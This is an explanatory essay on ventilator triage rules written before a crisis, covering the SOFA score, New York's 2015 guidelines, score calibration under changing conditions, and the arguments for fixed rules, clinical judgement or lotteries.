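# Triage Rules Fixed in Advance: How They Behave When Patients and Conditions Change

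## How a ventilator triage rule works and what can change beneath it

Triage means deciding who gets treatment first when there isn't enough for everyone. Armies developed it on the battlefield, and emergency departments use a mild form of it every day, treating the sickest patients first while the rest wait. A ventilator moves air in and out of the lungs of a patient who can no longer breathe well enough alone. A shortage of ventilators is a harder case because a patient who needs one and has to wait will often die waiting. In the years before COVID-19, many US states wrote rules for choosing among such patients. The rules were fixed, meaning that officials wrote them before the crisis and intended hospital staff to apply them as written during it.

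Ventilator triage rules are part of what US planners call crisis standards of care, the policies hospitals follow when a disaster makes it impossible to give everyone normal care. Normally, hospitals fill intensive-care beds by severity and order of arrival, and each doctor does the best for each patient. Under crisis standards, the aim is to do the best for all patients together. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), which succeeded a draft that many other states took as a model, defines this as saving the most lives. It therefore gives priority to the patients a ventilator is most likely to save. Patients who would probably recover without one, or would probably die even with one, get the lowest priority.

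### From SARS to the state guidelines

Some of this planning goes back to 2003, when an outbreak of SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) hit Toronto. The outbreak caused far fewer cases than a severe influenza pandemic would. *Development of a Critical Care Triage Protocol for Pandemic Influenza* (Frolic, Kata and Kraus, 2009) describes how it nevertheless led Ontario's health ministry to speed up its preparations for such a pandemic. A working group on intensive care produced a report in April 2006, *Critical Care During a Pandemic*, which Christian (2006) wrote on the group's behalf. The group looked for an existing triage system for intensive care and found none, so it assembled one. It took the idea of a limit on the resources any one patient may use from military medicine, and it ranked patients with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score that intensive-care doctors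 already knew.

A working group of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine drew up the SOFA score at a conference in Versailles in 1994, according to *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, a paper on whether it needs updating. Vincent, Moreno, Takala and colleagues (1996) published it two years later in *The SOFA (Sepsis-related Organ Failure Assessment) score to describe organ dysfunction/failure*. They wanted a common way to describe how a patient's organs were failing from day to day. They did not intend it to predict who would die, although they accepted that any measure of failing organs would have some connection with death, as *The SOFA score*, a review of the score's development, explains. Nor did they derive the points from data on deaths. *Describing organ dysfunction in the intensive care unit*, a study of 20,000 patients, contrasts SOFA, which experts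 built by consensus, with rival scores whose designers fitted them statistically. Other researchers later used SOFA to predict death anyway, and *Evaluation of SOFA-based models for predicting mortality in the ICU* reviews the substantial literature on how well this works. Deciding who should get a ventilator was a third use, even further from the score's original purpose.

New York began work on ventilator triage at about the same time as Ontario, prompted by avian influenza. In March 2006 the state health department asked the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law, a standing body of doctors, lawyers, clergy and ethicists, to consider how ventilators should be allocated. The Task Force released a draft for public comment, *Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*, in 2007. A journal version, Powell, Christ and Birkhead's *Allocation of Ventilators in a Public Health Disaster*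 (2008), set out the draft's ethical basis, including a duty to care for each patient and a duty to use scarce resources well. The Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the US government on health, published national guidance on crisis standards of care in 2009 and a longer framework for disaster response in 2012. Also in 2012, during Superstorm Sandy, Bellevue Hospital in New York City used an adapted version of the Ontario protocol. Staff expected to lose power within two hours, and a triage committee had to choose the six intensive-care patients who would get electricity from a backup generator.

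New York's final version appeared in 2015, with new chapters for children and newborns. The state thought a rule necessary because it forecast a ventilator shortage in a severe pandemic. New York had 8,991 ventilators, including 1,750 in a stockpile, but patients were already using most of those in hospitals, so only 2,836 would be free at any moment. In a moderate pandemic like those of 1957 and 1968, influenza patients would need 2,264 at the peak, fewer than the number free. In a pandemic like that of 1918, they would need 18,619, leaving a shortfall of 15,783. The Task Force calculated the 1918-level need by multiplying the moderate figure by about 8.2, the ratio of the 1918 death rate to the 1968 rate, and warned that this method probably overstated the need. It also argued that buying more ventilators would eventually stop helping because there would be too few trained staff to run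 them.

When COVID-19 arrived, about half the states had comparable public guidelines. In *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues searched all 50 states and the District of Columbia and found 26 guidelines as of May 10, 2020. Fifteen used SOFA to rank adults, and three others used a modified version. Twenty-two discussed taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. None mentioned anyone validating the rule by checking, on real patients, that it selects the people it is meant to select.

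### How the score adds up

SOFA scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, with more points for worse function, so the total runs from 0 to 24. The table shows the two ends of each scale and the points for two invented patients.

| Organ system | Measure | 0 points | 4 points | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | PaO2/FiO2 ratio | above 400 | 100 or less, on breathing support | 4 | 4 |
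| Blood clotting | Platelets, thousands per microlitre | above 150 | 20 or less | 1 | 0 |
| Circulation | Blood pressure and the drugs that support it | normal pressure | high-dose drugs | 3 | 0 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine, mg/dL | below 1.2 | above 5.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Liver | Bilirubin, mg/dL | below 1.2 | above 12.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | below 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **9** | **4** |

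The PaO2/FiO2 ratio is the pressure of oxygen in the arteries divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A patient on 80% oxygen with an arterial oxygen pressure of 70 mmHg has a ratio of about 88. Patients A and B are both on ventilators with ratios below 100, so each gets the full 4 points. Patient B has nothing else wrong. Patient A also has a platelet count of 120 (1 point), a creatinine of 1.5, which suggests mild kidney impairment (1 point), and is receiving a low dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure (3 points).

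Patient A scores 3 points for circulation because of the norepinephrine. If the patient's blood pressure were low but the doctor had not yet started the drug, circulation would score 1 and the total would be 7. The score therefore depends partly on treatment, and here the 2-point difference is enough to change the patient's priority. The score also counts every organ system equally and does not distinguish damage caused by the present illness from damage that has been there for years. Someone with long-standing kidney disease who is admitted with an unrelated pneumonia still gets points for the kidney damage.

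### From the score to the ventilator

The New York guideline applies to every patient in an acute-care hospital who needs a ventilator, whatever the diagnosis. The Task Force worried that favoring one disease would tempt people to misreport diagnoses. The patient's own doctor collects the measurements, but a triage officer or committee with no direct contact with the patient makes the decision. This lets the doctor keep acting for the patient without also having to ration ventilators.

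The doctor first checks for exclusion criteria, which are conditions that cause immediate or near-immediate death even with aggressive treatment: certain kinds of cardiac arrest, low blood pressure that does not respond to fluids and drugs, brain injury with no movement in response to pain, burns with a predicted survival of 10% or less, and any other condition with an equally poor outlook. The 2007 draft also excluded patients on kidney dialysis and some patients with metastatic cancer. The Task Force dropped both exclusions after deciding that "survival" meant surviving the present illness, since neither condition means that death is near.

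The second step turns the SOFA score into one of three priority tiers. Red, the highest, is for patients with scores of 0 to 7 or failure of a single organ. Yellow is for scores of 8 to 11, and these patients get whatever ventilators remain once every red patient has one. Blue is for scores above 11 and for anyone with an exclusion criterion, and these patients get no ventilator while the shortage lasts. A separate green code is for patients who do not need a ventilator. Patient B, with 4 points, is red, and Patient A, with 9, is yellow. If there are more red patients than ventilators, the committee holds a lottery each time a ventilator becomes free. It may not use the scores to choose between two red patients, because the Task Force did not think that a 5 reliably means a better chance than a 6. The one exception is that a child goes before an adult in the same tier.

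The third step is the time trial, a set period on the ventilator after which a patient who has not improved may lose it to another patient. The official assessments come after 48 hours, after 120 hours, and then every 48 hours.

| Tier | At the start | After 48 hours | After 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 to 7, or single organ failure | 0 to 7 and lower than at the start; or up to 11 and lower, for a patient who began in yellow | 0 to 7 and progressively lower |
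| Yellow | 8 to 11 | 0 to 7 and unchanged | 0 to 7, down by fewer than 3 points since 48 hours |
| Blue | above 11, or an exclusion criterion | above 11; 8 to 11 and unchanged; or an exclusion criterion | above 11; 0 to 7 and unchanged; or an exclusion criterion |

Suppose that Patient A gets a free ventilator. If the score has dropped from 9 to 8 after two days, Patient A moves up to red, the top tier, but if it is still 9, Patient A moves down to blue, the bottom tier. Only Patient B's lungs are affected, so the score can fall only if the oxygen ratio rises above 100. An improvement from 60 to 95 leaves the score at 4. If the score doesn't change, Patient B is in yellow after two days and blue after five, even though the same score would have earned the highest priority on arrival. Even a real recovery may not be enough for red. If the score fell from 4 to 3 in the first two days, the further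 three-point fall needed for red would mean normal lungs. The chart also has no row for a patient who scores 8 to 11 after 120 hours, although the accompanying text requires a score of 7 or less.

However bad their results, patients are taken off a ventilator only if a red patient is waiting. The committee then draws lots among the blue patients, or among the yellow ones if there are no blue. If every ventilated patient is red, the newcomer waits. An earlier proposal by Hick and O'Laughlin, which influenced the New York draft, would have let a newcomer with better prospects displace a patient who was stable or even improving. New York's clinical advisers rejected this, arguing that doctors could no longer stand up for their own patients if each patient's place depended on who arrived next.

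The intervals of 48 and 120 hours reflect the advisers' guess about how long treatment for severe influenza would take to show a benefit. The Task Force said that the right length would remain unknown until data on the actual virus came in. It listed the length of the trials, the exclusion criteria and the SOFA cut-offs as the parts that might need changing during a pandemic. *How Common SOFA and Ventilator Time Trial Criteria Would Have Performed* is one attempt to estimate by simulation whether the trials would have done good or harm in 2020.

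### Two ways for a score to be right

A rule of this kind depends on how accurately its score predicts a patient's chances, and that accuracy has two parts, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients who die above those who survive. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted death rates match observed ones. If a well-calibrated score predicts that 30% of a group will die, about 30% do.

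An example with 200 hypothetical patients shows that one can occur without the other. Of the 100 healthier patients, 20 die, and of the 100 sicker patients, 80 die.

| Score | Predicted deaths, healthier 100 | Predicted deaths, sicker 100 | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks well, right numbers | 20 | 80 | 0.80 | Good |
| Ranks well, wrong numbers | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | Poor: twice as many die as predicted |
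| Does not rank, right total | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | Good overall, wrong within each half |

The AUROC of 0.80 comes from comparing every patient who died with every patient who survived. In 64% of these pairs, the patient who died was in the sicker half and the survivor was in the healthier half. In another 32%, both were in the same half, which is a tie and counts as half. Halving the predictions doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays at 0.80. The score that gives everyone a 50% chance predicts the total of 100 deaths exactly, but it can't help choose between two patients.

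If a hospital worked its way up from the lowest score until the ventilators ran out, only the ranking of patients would matter. New York's rule has cut-offs, which make sense only if the scores correspond to roughly the risks the planners had in mind. MDCalc, a website of clinical calculators, gives death rates by initial SOFA score: 20.2% for 4 to 5, 21.5% for 6 to 7, 33.3% for 8 to 9, 50.0% for 10 to 11 and 95.2% for 12 to 14. On these figures the line at 11 looks sensible, since the death rate nearly doubles just above it. The line at 7 is harder to defend as a natural break, because the death rate rises less across it (from 21.5% to 33.3%) than within the red tier (from zero to 21.5%). Patient A, in the yellow tier, would have about a two-in-three chance of surviving.

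### How conditions can shift

Death rates like these come from particular patients in particular hospitals. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a rule was built for and those in which people use it. It can arise in several ways, which affect a triage rule differently.

Case-mix shift is a change in which patients arrive, while the link between score and outcome stays the same. Pandemics are known for such shifts. Seasonal influenza is most dangerous to the very young and the old, whereas the 1918 virus caused the most deaths among healthy young adults. The New York planners expected a shift too, with most patients who had influenza and no other illness having failing lungs but little else wrong, and therefore low scores. If half the patients score 4 to 5, the other half score 6 to 7, and they die at exactly the rates MDCalc lists, the score is perfectly calibrated but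 ranks patients barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. Nearly everyone is red, so almost all the decisions are made by lottery.

An outcome shift changes how often patients with a given score die, without changing the scores themselves. A new virus may damage the lungs in a way that takes weeks to heal. Patients who would normally survive may die when each nurse has three times the usual number to look after, and a new drug may lower the death rate again halfway through a pandemic. If the risk rises or falls by a similar proportion at every score, the scores still rank patients as well as before but are no longer calibrated, as in the second line of the table of invented scores. The cut-off at 11 then no longer marks the intended level of risk. If the change is larger for some organs than for others, the ranking also becomes less accurate. Studies of the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic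 had already cast doubt on SOFA as a guide to individual patients. The Task Force cited them but kept the score pending something better. A separate literature covers how SOFA performed with COVID-19 patients.

Using the rule can also change death rates in a way that helps make its predictions come true. If a hospital gave no ventilator to anyone who scored above 11 and almost all of these patients died, its records would show a death rate near 100% for high scores, which would look like proof that the cut-off was right. But a new treatment might have let a third of them live if they had had a ventilator. The hospital couldn't learn this from its records, because nobody in that group got one.

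People may also change what they do once they know the rule. The Task Force foresaw that patients and families might give doctors inaccurate information as the exclusion criteria became well known, and that people who live permanently on a ventilator might avoid the hospital for fear of losing the ventilator, since the rule applies to them once they arrive. The rule would then cause the patients in the hospital's data to differ from those in the population.

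### Prediction, values and the threshold between them

Every triage rule contains a prediction, which may be at fault when the rule gives a result that looks wrong. Evidence can show the prediction to be false. New York's rule uses the SOFA score, which the Task Force chose as a stand-in for the risk of death. Suppose one ventilator is free, Patients A and B both need it, and whoever goes without it will die. On the MDCalc figures, Patient B would survive in about 80 of 100 such cases if given the ventilator, and Patient A in about 67. Always choosing B would save about 80 people, compared with about 73 for a coin toss. That gain of about seven lives depends on the death rates being right for the patients actually being treated. If an outcome shift reversed those rates, the rule would save fewer people than a coin toss.

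A rule also contains a value judgement about what is worth achieving and for whom. New York counts how many patients survive the present illness, not how many years they may go on to live. It refused to give health workers priority, partly because a nurse sick enough to need a ventilator is unlikely to be back at work in time to help anyone. Other states used the same score, SOFA, but made different value judgements, and a better score would not settle which state was right. Piscitello and colleagues found that Maryland, Massachusetts, Oklahoma and Pennsylvania combined SOFA with an assessment of conditions that shorten life, and that Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania gave an advantage to health workers and other key staff.

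The decision threshold joins the two. It is the score, or the probability, at which the action changes, and setting it requires a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. A hospital can refuse a ventilator to someone who would have lived, or give it to someone who dies anyway while a patient who could have used it waits. A lower cut-off produces more of the first error and fewer of the second. How bad the second error is depends on how many people are waiting, which changes from week to week. When nobody is waiting, it causes no deaths. The Task Force allowed for that case by letting blue patients have a ventilator when no one else needs it. Otherwise, the cut-offs of 7 and 11 stay the same, whether the hospital is short of two ventilators or two hundred.

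## The case for fixing the rule in advance and applying it as written

New York's planners accepted that a rule can be too rigid, but they preferred fixed cut-offs to the likely alternative, in which whoever was on duty would decide who got the next ventilator. Ontario's planners took a similar view, as did the physicians Douglas White and Bernard Lo, whose model policy many US hospitals adopted in 2020. They argue, roughly, that doctors who decide under pressure are inconsistent and open to bias. In their view, a rule chosen before anyone knows who will need it is more impartial, the public can read it and object to it, and doctors are spared from choosing between their own patients. They also argue that the rule will save more lives than doctors would without it, if the emergency resembles the one the planners foresaw.

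### Decisions at the bedside

Powell and colleagues argued that without a plan, the choice falls to exhausted frontline staff who already carry more than their share of a disaster. When they presented the New York draft, many health workers brought up Hurricane Katrina, after which police had arrested several medical staff over what they did in the emergency. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law considered leaving the choice to doctors' judgement. Each doctor would then decide about one patient at a time with no common standard, so a patient's chances would depend on the doctor, the hospital and the district. The Task Force did grant that experienced doctors have clinical wisdom and that patients might feel comfortable relying on it. Christian also worried that a few very sick patients early in a pandemic could use up all the resources before others with an equal need arrived.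 Walsh and Nolan, intensive-care doctors in New York City who would have had to make these choices, wrote in *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds*, a reply to White and Lo's article of the same name, that any rationing should follow a principled algorithm.

The best general evidence for this part of the case comes from psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and a statistical formula had predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or reoffending on parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. Grove and colleagues later reviewed 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. One reason is that people, unlike a formula, don't always give the same answer for the same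 data. Meehl did allow that a clinician should depart from the formula in rare cases.

Meehl's findings may not carry over fully to triage. Researchers had usually fitted his formulas to past cases and then tested them on similar new ones, whereas experts agreed on SOFA's equal weights without such fitting. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that formulas with equal weights also tend to beat human judges, which makes this difference less important. But they do so only if each item still predicts the outcome in the direction the formula assumes, and a new disease can change that direction.

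A written rule makes decisions consistent only where everyone uses the same rule and measures in the same way, which is why the New York Task Force wanted its guideline to apply to the whole state at once. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (Wunsch, Hill and colleagues, 2020) applied New York's guideline and White and Lo's to 40,439 admissions of ventilated patients in US intensive care in 2014 and 2015. New York's put 8.9% of admissions in the lowest tier and White and Lo's put 4.3%, but only 1.6% were in the lowest tier under both. Using the worst reading of the first 24 hours instead of the first reading changed the SOFA score in 60% of admissions, and changed it by 2 points or more in 18.6%. In *A retrospective cohort pilot study to evaluate a triage tool* (Christian, Hamielec and colleagues, 2009), which tried out the Ontario approach,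 the triage officers often disagreed and had little confidence in the categories they chose.

### White and Lo's version

White and Lo, like New York, wanted a rule, but they thought many of the existing ones were bad. Some states and professional societies excluded whole groups from intensive care, including people with advanced heart failure, severe chronic lung disease or severe cognitive impairment. In *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds*, White and Lo (2020) objected that these exclusions apply a test of long-term prognosis to some diseases and not to others, without explaining the difference. They also argued that the exclusions imply that some people's lives are not worth saving, and that they are too rigid for a crisis in which a severe shortage may give way to a surplus several days later.

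In White and Lo's scheme, everyone who would normally qualify for a ventilator stays eligible and gets a priority score from 1 to 8. The hospital treats patients with the lowest scores first, until the ventilators run out. One part of the score reflects the chance of leaving the hospital alive, which the hospital estimates from a measure of acute illness such as SOFA. The other part reflects illnesses that shorten life afterward, because White and Lo thought it relevant that one patient might lose 40 years of life and another only a few. The scheme subtracts points for health workers and others vital to the response, which raises their priority. Ties go to the younger patient, who has had less chance to live through the stages of life.

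A rule that ranks patients by score can handle a change in supply without being rewritten. If ten more ventilators arrive, the next ten patients in the ranking get them. The rule does not adjust to a change in who survives, because the ranking still comes from the same score. Suresh reported in *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?*, a University of Pittsburgh announcement, that hundreds of hospitals had adopted the framework or were about to.

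### Choosing before anyone knows who will be ill

Officials who write a rule years ahead can't favor a friend or a donor, since they don't know who will be competing for the last ventilator, but they do know which groups they belong to. Some members of Powell's workgroup opposed priority for health workers because it would look as though the people who devised the system had reserved places for themselves. White and Lo, both doctors, supported such priority because health workers save others and take risks to do it. The two groups disagreed, but because neither knew who would fall ill, they weren't arguing over individual patients.

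The rule also has to hold when staff know the patients it affects. The social theorist Jon Elster gave the standard account of this problem in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In Elster's sense, people bind themselves when they take a step now that makes them more likely to carry out a particular decision later. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. A time trial on a ventilator has the same structure. Most people might agree beforehand that a patient who hasn't improved should give up the ventilator to someone with better prospects, but staff may find that decision harder to carry out when they are standing next to the patient.

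Elster's argument shows that it can be rational for people to give up options when they expect their later judgement to be worse, but it assumes that they can foresee the danger. Circe had told Ulysses exactly what the Sirens would do, and his crew, with wax in their ears, could still steer around a rock. Elster later came to doubt how well the idea fits public institutions, pointing out in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions mostly bind others. State planners who write triage rules also bind others, but New York's guideline was voluntary. The Task Force feared that staff would set aside any rule that made them withdraw ventilators often, so the ethicists in Powell's workgroup wanted a rule that would force that choice as rarely as possible.

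### A rule the public can read

Publishing a triage rule lets people challenge it, which they cannot do when the standard exists only in a doctor's head. New York's guideline had been public for years when COVID-19 arrived, and on April 7, 2020, Disability Rights New York filed a federal civil rights complaint about it. Nine days later, the New York Civil Liberties Union (2020) wrote to the US health department's Office for Civil Rights about the complaint. Wunsch and colleagues report that a new version of White and Lo's policy appeared on April 22, 2020, after critics said that the original broke antidiscrimination law. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), a later version of White's model policy, no longer counts years of life beyond the first, so a patient who can expect 3 more years now ranks equally with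 one who can expect 30. Openness also had a drawback, because Wunsch's team found the April 2020 version too hard to turn into explicit criteria and tested the original instead.

A public rule also changes what people expect. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, illustrates this with a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, and nobody would if people believed that the government would never pay for dams and levees. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the sensible choice, and people build because they foresee this. A government that makes the best available decision at every step therefore ends up worse off than one that has committed itself to refusing. Inflation, the paper's main example, works similarly. A surprise rise in prices can reduce unemployment for a while, but once people learn to expect it, the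 inflation continues without reducing unemployment.

The equivalent in triage would be a committee with a reputation for making exceptions. Each exception might be justified, but doctors would soon present every patient as exceptional. This is an analogy; Kydland and Prescott offered no evidence about hospitals. Their argument also works even if the policymaker knows the size and timing of each action's effects, while planners facing an unknown virus know neither. They wanted rules that were slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, but a triage rule operates only in an emergency.

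### Separate triage teams

All these planners take the decision away from the patient's own doctor. White and Lo expected this to make decisions more objective and reduce treating doctors' distress. Powell and colleagues thought that burnout might otherwise do clinicians more lasting harm than the disaster itself. New York's Task Force wanted hospitals to hide patients' identities from the triage officer, since the officer would know some of them. The University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) adds a committee that automatically reviews any decision that could take life-sustaining treatment from one patient to give it to another.

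The separation doesn't strictly require a fixed rule, since a senior doctor with no patients of their own could decide by judgement and still spare colleagues the choice. But someone who has never met the patients needs some basis for deciding, and a score is easy to pass along. Pittsburgh's policy goes furthest, barring the officer from relying on any principle or belief not contained in the policy. New York was less strict. It limited urgent appeals to errors of procedure, but it also called for individual decisions that took in all relevant clinical factors.

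### When the emergency is a different one

Even if these arguments are right, a lottery would do just as well on every point so far. It is consistent and impartial, anyone can inspect it, and no doctor has to choose. The New York Task Force rejected a lottery as the main method because it would give ventilators to people too sick to benefit and so save fewer lives. The reason to prefer a score is therefore that it identifies the patients a ventilator is most likely to save, which depends on conditions being close enough to those the planners had in mind. If they aren't, every hospital that follows the rule will make the same mistake, whereas doctors deciding individually would at least make different ones.

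Christian justified Ontario's cut-off, which excluded patients with SOFA scores above 11, by saying that more than 90% of them die even with full intensive care in normal times, and expected the rate in a pandemic to be at least as high. In Wunsch's pre-pandemic data, 39% of the patients in New York's lowest tier, which uses the same cut-off along with some exclusion criteria, survived to leave the hospital. So Christian's mortality figure may have been too high even before conditions changed.

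The timing of reassessment raises the same problem. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients*, a study of COVID-19 patients at several hospitals, provides some of the better evidence that a rule written beforehand can work. It concluded that a French protocol, which drew on an earlier one for influenza, could help save more lives when intensive care was full. The protocol revises each patient's priority after 7 to 10 days, the typical turning point of the disease. New York's second check, on day five, comes before that point. Another cohort study reached a discouraging conclusion, stated in its title, *Proposed intensive care unit triage models lack predictive validity for hospital mortality*.

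The drafters knew that a rule written in advance might prove wrong. Christian wrote that nobody could develop a perfect protocol in advance, and offered Ontario's as guidance for the first days to weeks, after which planners would have to check the results and modify it. New York's Task Force declined to make its guideline a binding regulation partly because nobody had tried it in a real emergency. Pittsburgh's 2021 policy suggests replacing SOFA with another score, LAPS2, because of evidence that SOFA was poor at predicting which COVID-19 patients would survive. The drafters defend a rule that staff follow as written until someone with the authority to change it does so.

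### How likely a change has to be

Suppose that for every 100 ventilators, the rule saves 60 patients if conditions are as expected and 48 if they have changed, while doctors using their judgement save 54 either way.

| | Conditions as foreseen | Conditions changed | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 60 | 48 | 54 |
| Judgement | 54 | 54 | 54 |

If *p* is the chance that conditions have changed, the rule saves 60 − 12*p* patients on average, which is more than 54 when *p* is below one half. The average is 57 when *p* is one quarter and 51 when it is three quarters.

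Small changes in the assumptions shift the break-even point considerably. If the rule saved only 42 patients in changed conditions, it would be the better choice only while the chance of a change was below one third. If instead the rule's results were as first assumed, but judgement saved 50 patients rather than 54 in changed conditions because doctors had never seen the disease before, the rule would be better up to a chance of three quarters. Planners would have to guess all of these figures, including the one for judgement.

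Because of that last uncertainty, a common reply to critics of SOFA is that a flawed rule may still be better than a habit nobody has examined. At a panel that CHEST Physician reported on, Chenell Donadee, an intensive-care director at the University of Pittsburgh, defended scoring systems on the grounds that "some evidence is better than no evidence." Randy Wax, who had served on Ontario's working group, took the other side. He cited inaccurate predictions of death and incomplete data during both H1N1 and COVID-19, and argued that hospitals could build a better score quickly by sharing data.

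Donadee's point is a fair objection to the assumption that doctors would do well without a rule. Doctors already ration informally when beds are short, and unless someone records their choices, nobody knows how many lives those choices save. In the example, if doctors' judgement saved only 45 patients per 100 ventilators, the rule would be better even in changed conditions, where it saves 48. But old evidence about a score may not hold for a new disease, and a score that ranks the new patients wrongly can do worse than drawing lots.

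## The case for clinical judgement and the case for equal chances

Critics of ranking patients by a fixed score propose two very different replacements. Some want doctors to judge each patient's chances of survival individually, within public principles. They still aim to save as many lives as possible, but think a score like SOFA is a poor way to do it. Others want patients to have equal chances of treatment, through a lottery or something close to one. Many of them would object to the ranking even if the score predicted survival perfectly, because it can leave the people at the bottom with no chance of treatment.

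### Individual assessment with consultation

The *Template* from ASPR TRACIE, an information service of the US health department's preparedness agency, is a model document that hospitals can adapt for their emergency plans, although it carries a disclaimer that it isn't official policy. Drawing on experience from COVID-19, its contributors concluded that SOFA is inappropriate as the main way to allocate scarce resources, because it predicts death poorly and because it harms disadvantaged groups by failing to distinguish old kidney damage from new. One of the contributors was John Hick, whose earlier proposal with O'Laughlin had influenced New York's draft.

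A doctor who reads the record of a patient with long-standing kidney disease can see that the kidneys are no worse than before and judge how much they matter in this illness. The template calls for this kind of assessment, based on the patient's diagnosis and other conditions. Doctors may consider only short-term survival, such as over the next six months, and must not consider disability, quality of life or a person's role in the community. They may still use SOFA to follow a patient's progress or compare how sick the patients in two units are.

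The contributors also thought the triage teams in older plans had worked badly. Hospitals had trouble deciding when to call the team, and its members were often the wrong people for the problem, so many doctors ended up rationing without support. The template therefore calls for more consultation as the stakes rise.

| Consequences | Example | Consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Keeping the most capable ventilators for the patients with the most complex needs | None, unless the choice is outside the doctor's usual practice |
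| Moderate | Shortening or delaying dialysis | Required, with a report to the hospital's emergency managers |
| High | Choosing between patients for a ventilator, or taking one away | A triage team: the chief medical officer or a stand-in, two intensive-care clinicians not treating the patient, and an ethicist |

How much planning is possible depends on what the hospital knows. In reactive triage, such as just after a mass-casualty incident, nobody knows how many patients are coming. Doctors decide with the information they have, get a similarly trained colleague to agree if they can, and reassess low-priority patients when resources allow. Proactive triage begins once the hospital knows the number of patients and its own supplies, usually within an hour or two of such an incident. Managers can then transfer patients, stretch supplies and tighten restrictions in proportion to the shortage,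 which New York's fixed cut-offs don't allow. ASPR TRACIE expects taking a ventilator from one patient for another to be extremely rare.

In a new pandemic, a hospital may know exactly how many ventilators it has weeks before anyone knows who survives on them. Doctors can change their estimates as they learn, which is the main attraction of clinical judgement when conditions change. Although the template cites evidence that SOFA predicts poorly, it cites none that doctors predict better.

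### Care withheld without saying so

The template also warns against what it calls implicit triage, in which a doctor withholds treatment the patient would normally get because it seems inappropriate in the circumstances, but doesn't tell the patient or family that this is the reason. For example, a doctor might decide not to put an elderly patient on a ventilator and tell the family that it "wouldn't help," when nobody knows whether it would. Such decisions often rest on too little information and are open to bias, especially about age. To prevent them, the template tells doctors to start treatment unless there is clear evidence of overwhelming mortality. It also tells them to consult an experienced colleague before withholding treatment, unless the decision is part of their usual practice.

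Some evidence suggests that implicit triage happened during COVID-19. Bex, Guinness and colleagues (2025), in *Association between critical care occupancy and code status decisions during resource scarcity*, studied 2,122 adults with COVID-19 at Geneva University Hospital in 2020. They counted the patients whose code status, an instruction about how far treatment should go, ruled out intensive care. When the number of critical-care patients reached 100 to 119% of the hospital's pre-pandemic capacity, the odds of such an instruction were 1.61 times as high as when it was below 100%. At 140% or more, they were 1.71 times as high. These figures allow for age, other illnesses and the severity of breathing problems. Switzerland had national triage guidelines at the time but did not officially put them into effect.

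Patients with private hospital insurance had about half the odds of an instruction against intensive care. That looks like unfairness a written rule should prevent, although insured patients may have asked for more treatment. The link with occupancy is also uncertain. The hospital didn't record doctors' reasons in a standard way, and the researchers had no measure of frailty. Occupancy above 100% didn't necessarily mean that no bed was free, because the hospital had added beds. When Bex and colleagues left out 302 patients with ambiguous instructions, the link became slightly weaker and was no longer statistically significant.

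Clinical judgement can vary even without a pandemic. In *Applying journey mapping and human-centered design to improve critical care delivery*, a study at a US veterans' hospital, staff reported that admission to intensive care depended partly on the doctor's preferences. They blamed the lack of explicit criteria. Supporters of the template could reply that these doctors were working without its safeguards, but they have yet to show that the safeguards would make much difference on a crowded ward.

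### Principles in Italy and Britain

Italy's society for anesthesia and intensive care, SIAARTI, had to write its guidance after the crisis had begun. *Clinical Ethics Recommendations for the Allocation of Intensive Care Treatments* (Vergano, Bertolini and colleagues, 2020), issued in March 2020, set out 15 recommendations, with no score and no cut-offs. Hospitals could adapt the criteria to local conditions. Doctors were to weigh age, other illnesses and general functioning, reassess every patient daily, and seek a second opinion in difficult cases. If they refused someone intensive care, they had to explain and record the decision.

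Because they wrote so late, the Italian doctors could use what they had seen of the disease. They knew that patients might need help with breathing for weeks, which New York's planners could only guess at. But they wrote that an age limit might eventually be necessary without saying what it should be. Two hospitals could therefore follow the guidance and set different limits, or one could set no limit at all. ASPR TRACIE, by contrast, allows age to count only where it independently affects the prognosis for the patient's illness.

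Guidance based on principles can also end up with a cut-off. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, published its *COVID-19 rapid guideline* (2020) on March 20. It asked doctors to consider the patient's wishes, other illnesses and the severity of the present one. But the guideline's flowchart also divided patients by the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill), and gave a score of 5 or more as an example of "more frail." The scale depends heavily on how much help someone needs in daily life, so a healthy 30-year-old with a learning disability who needs help with money and transport could score 5 without being any less likely to survive.

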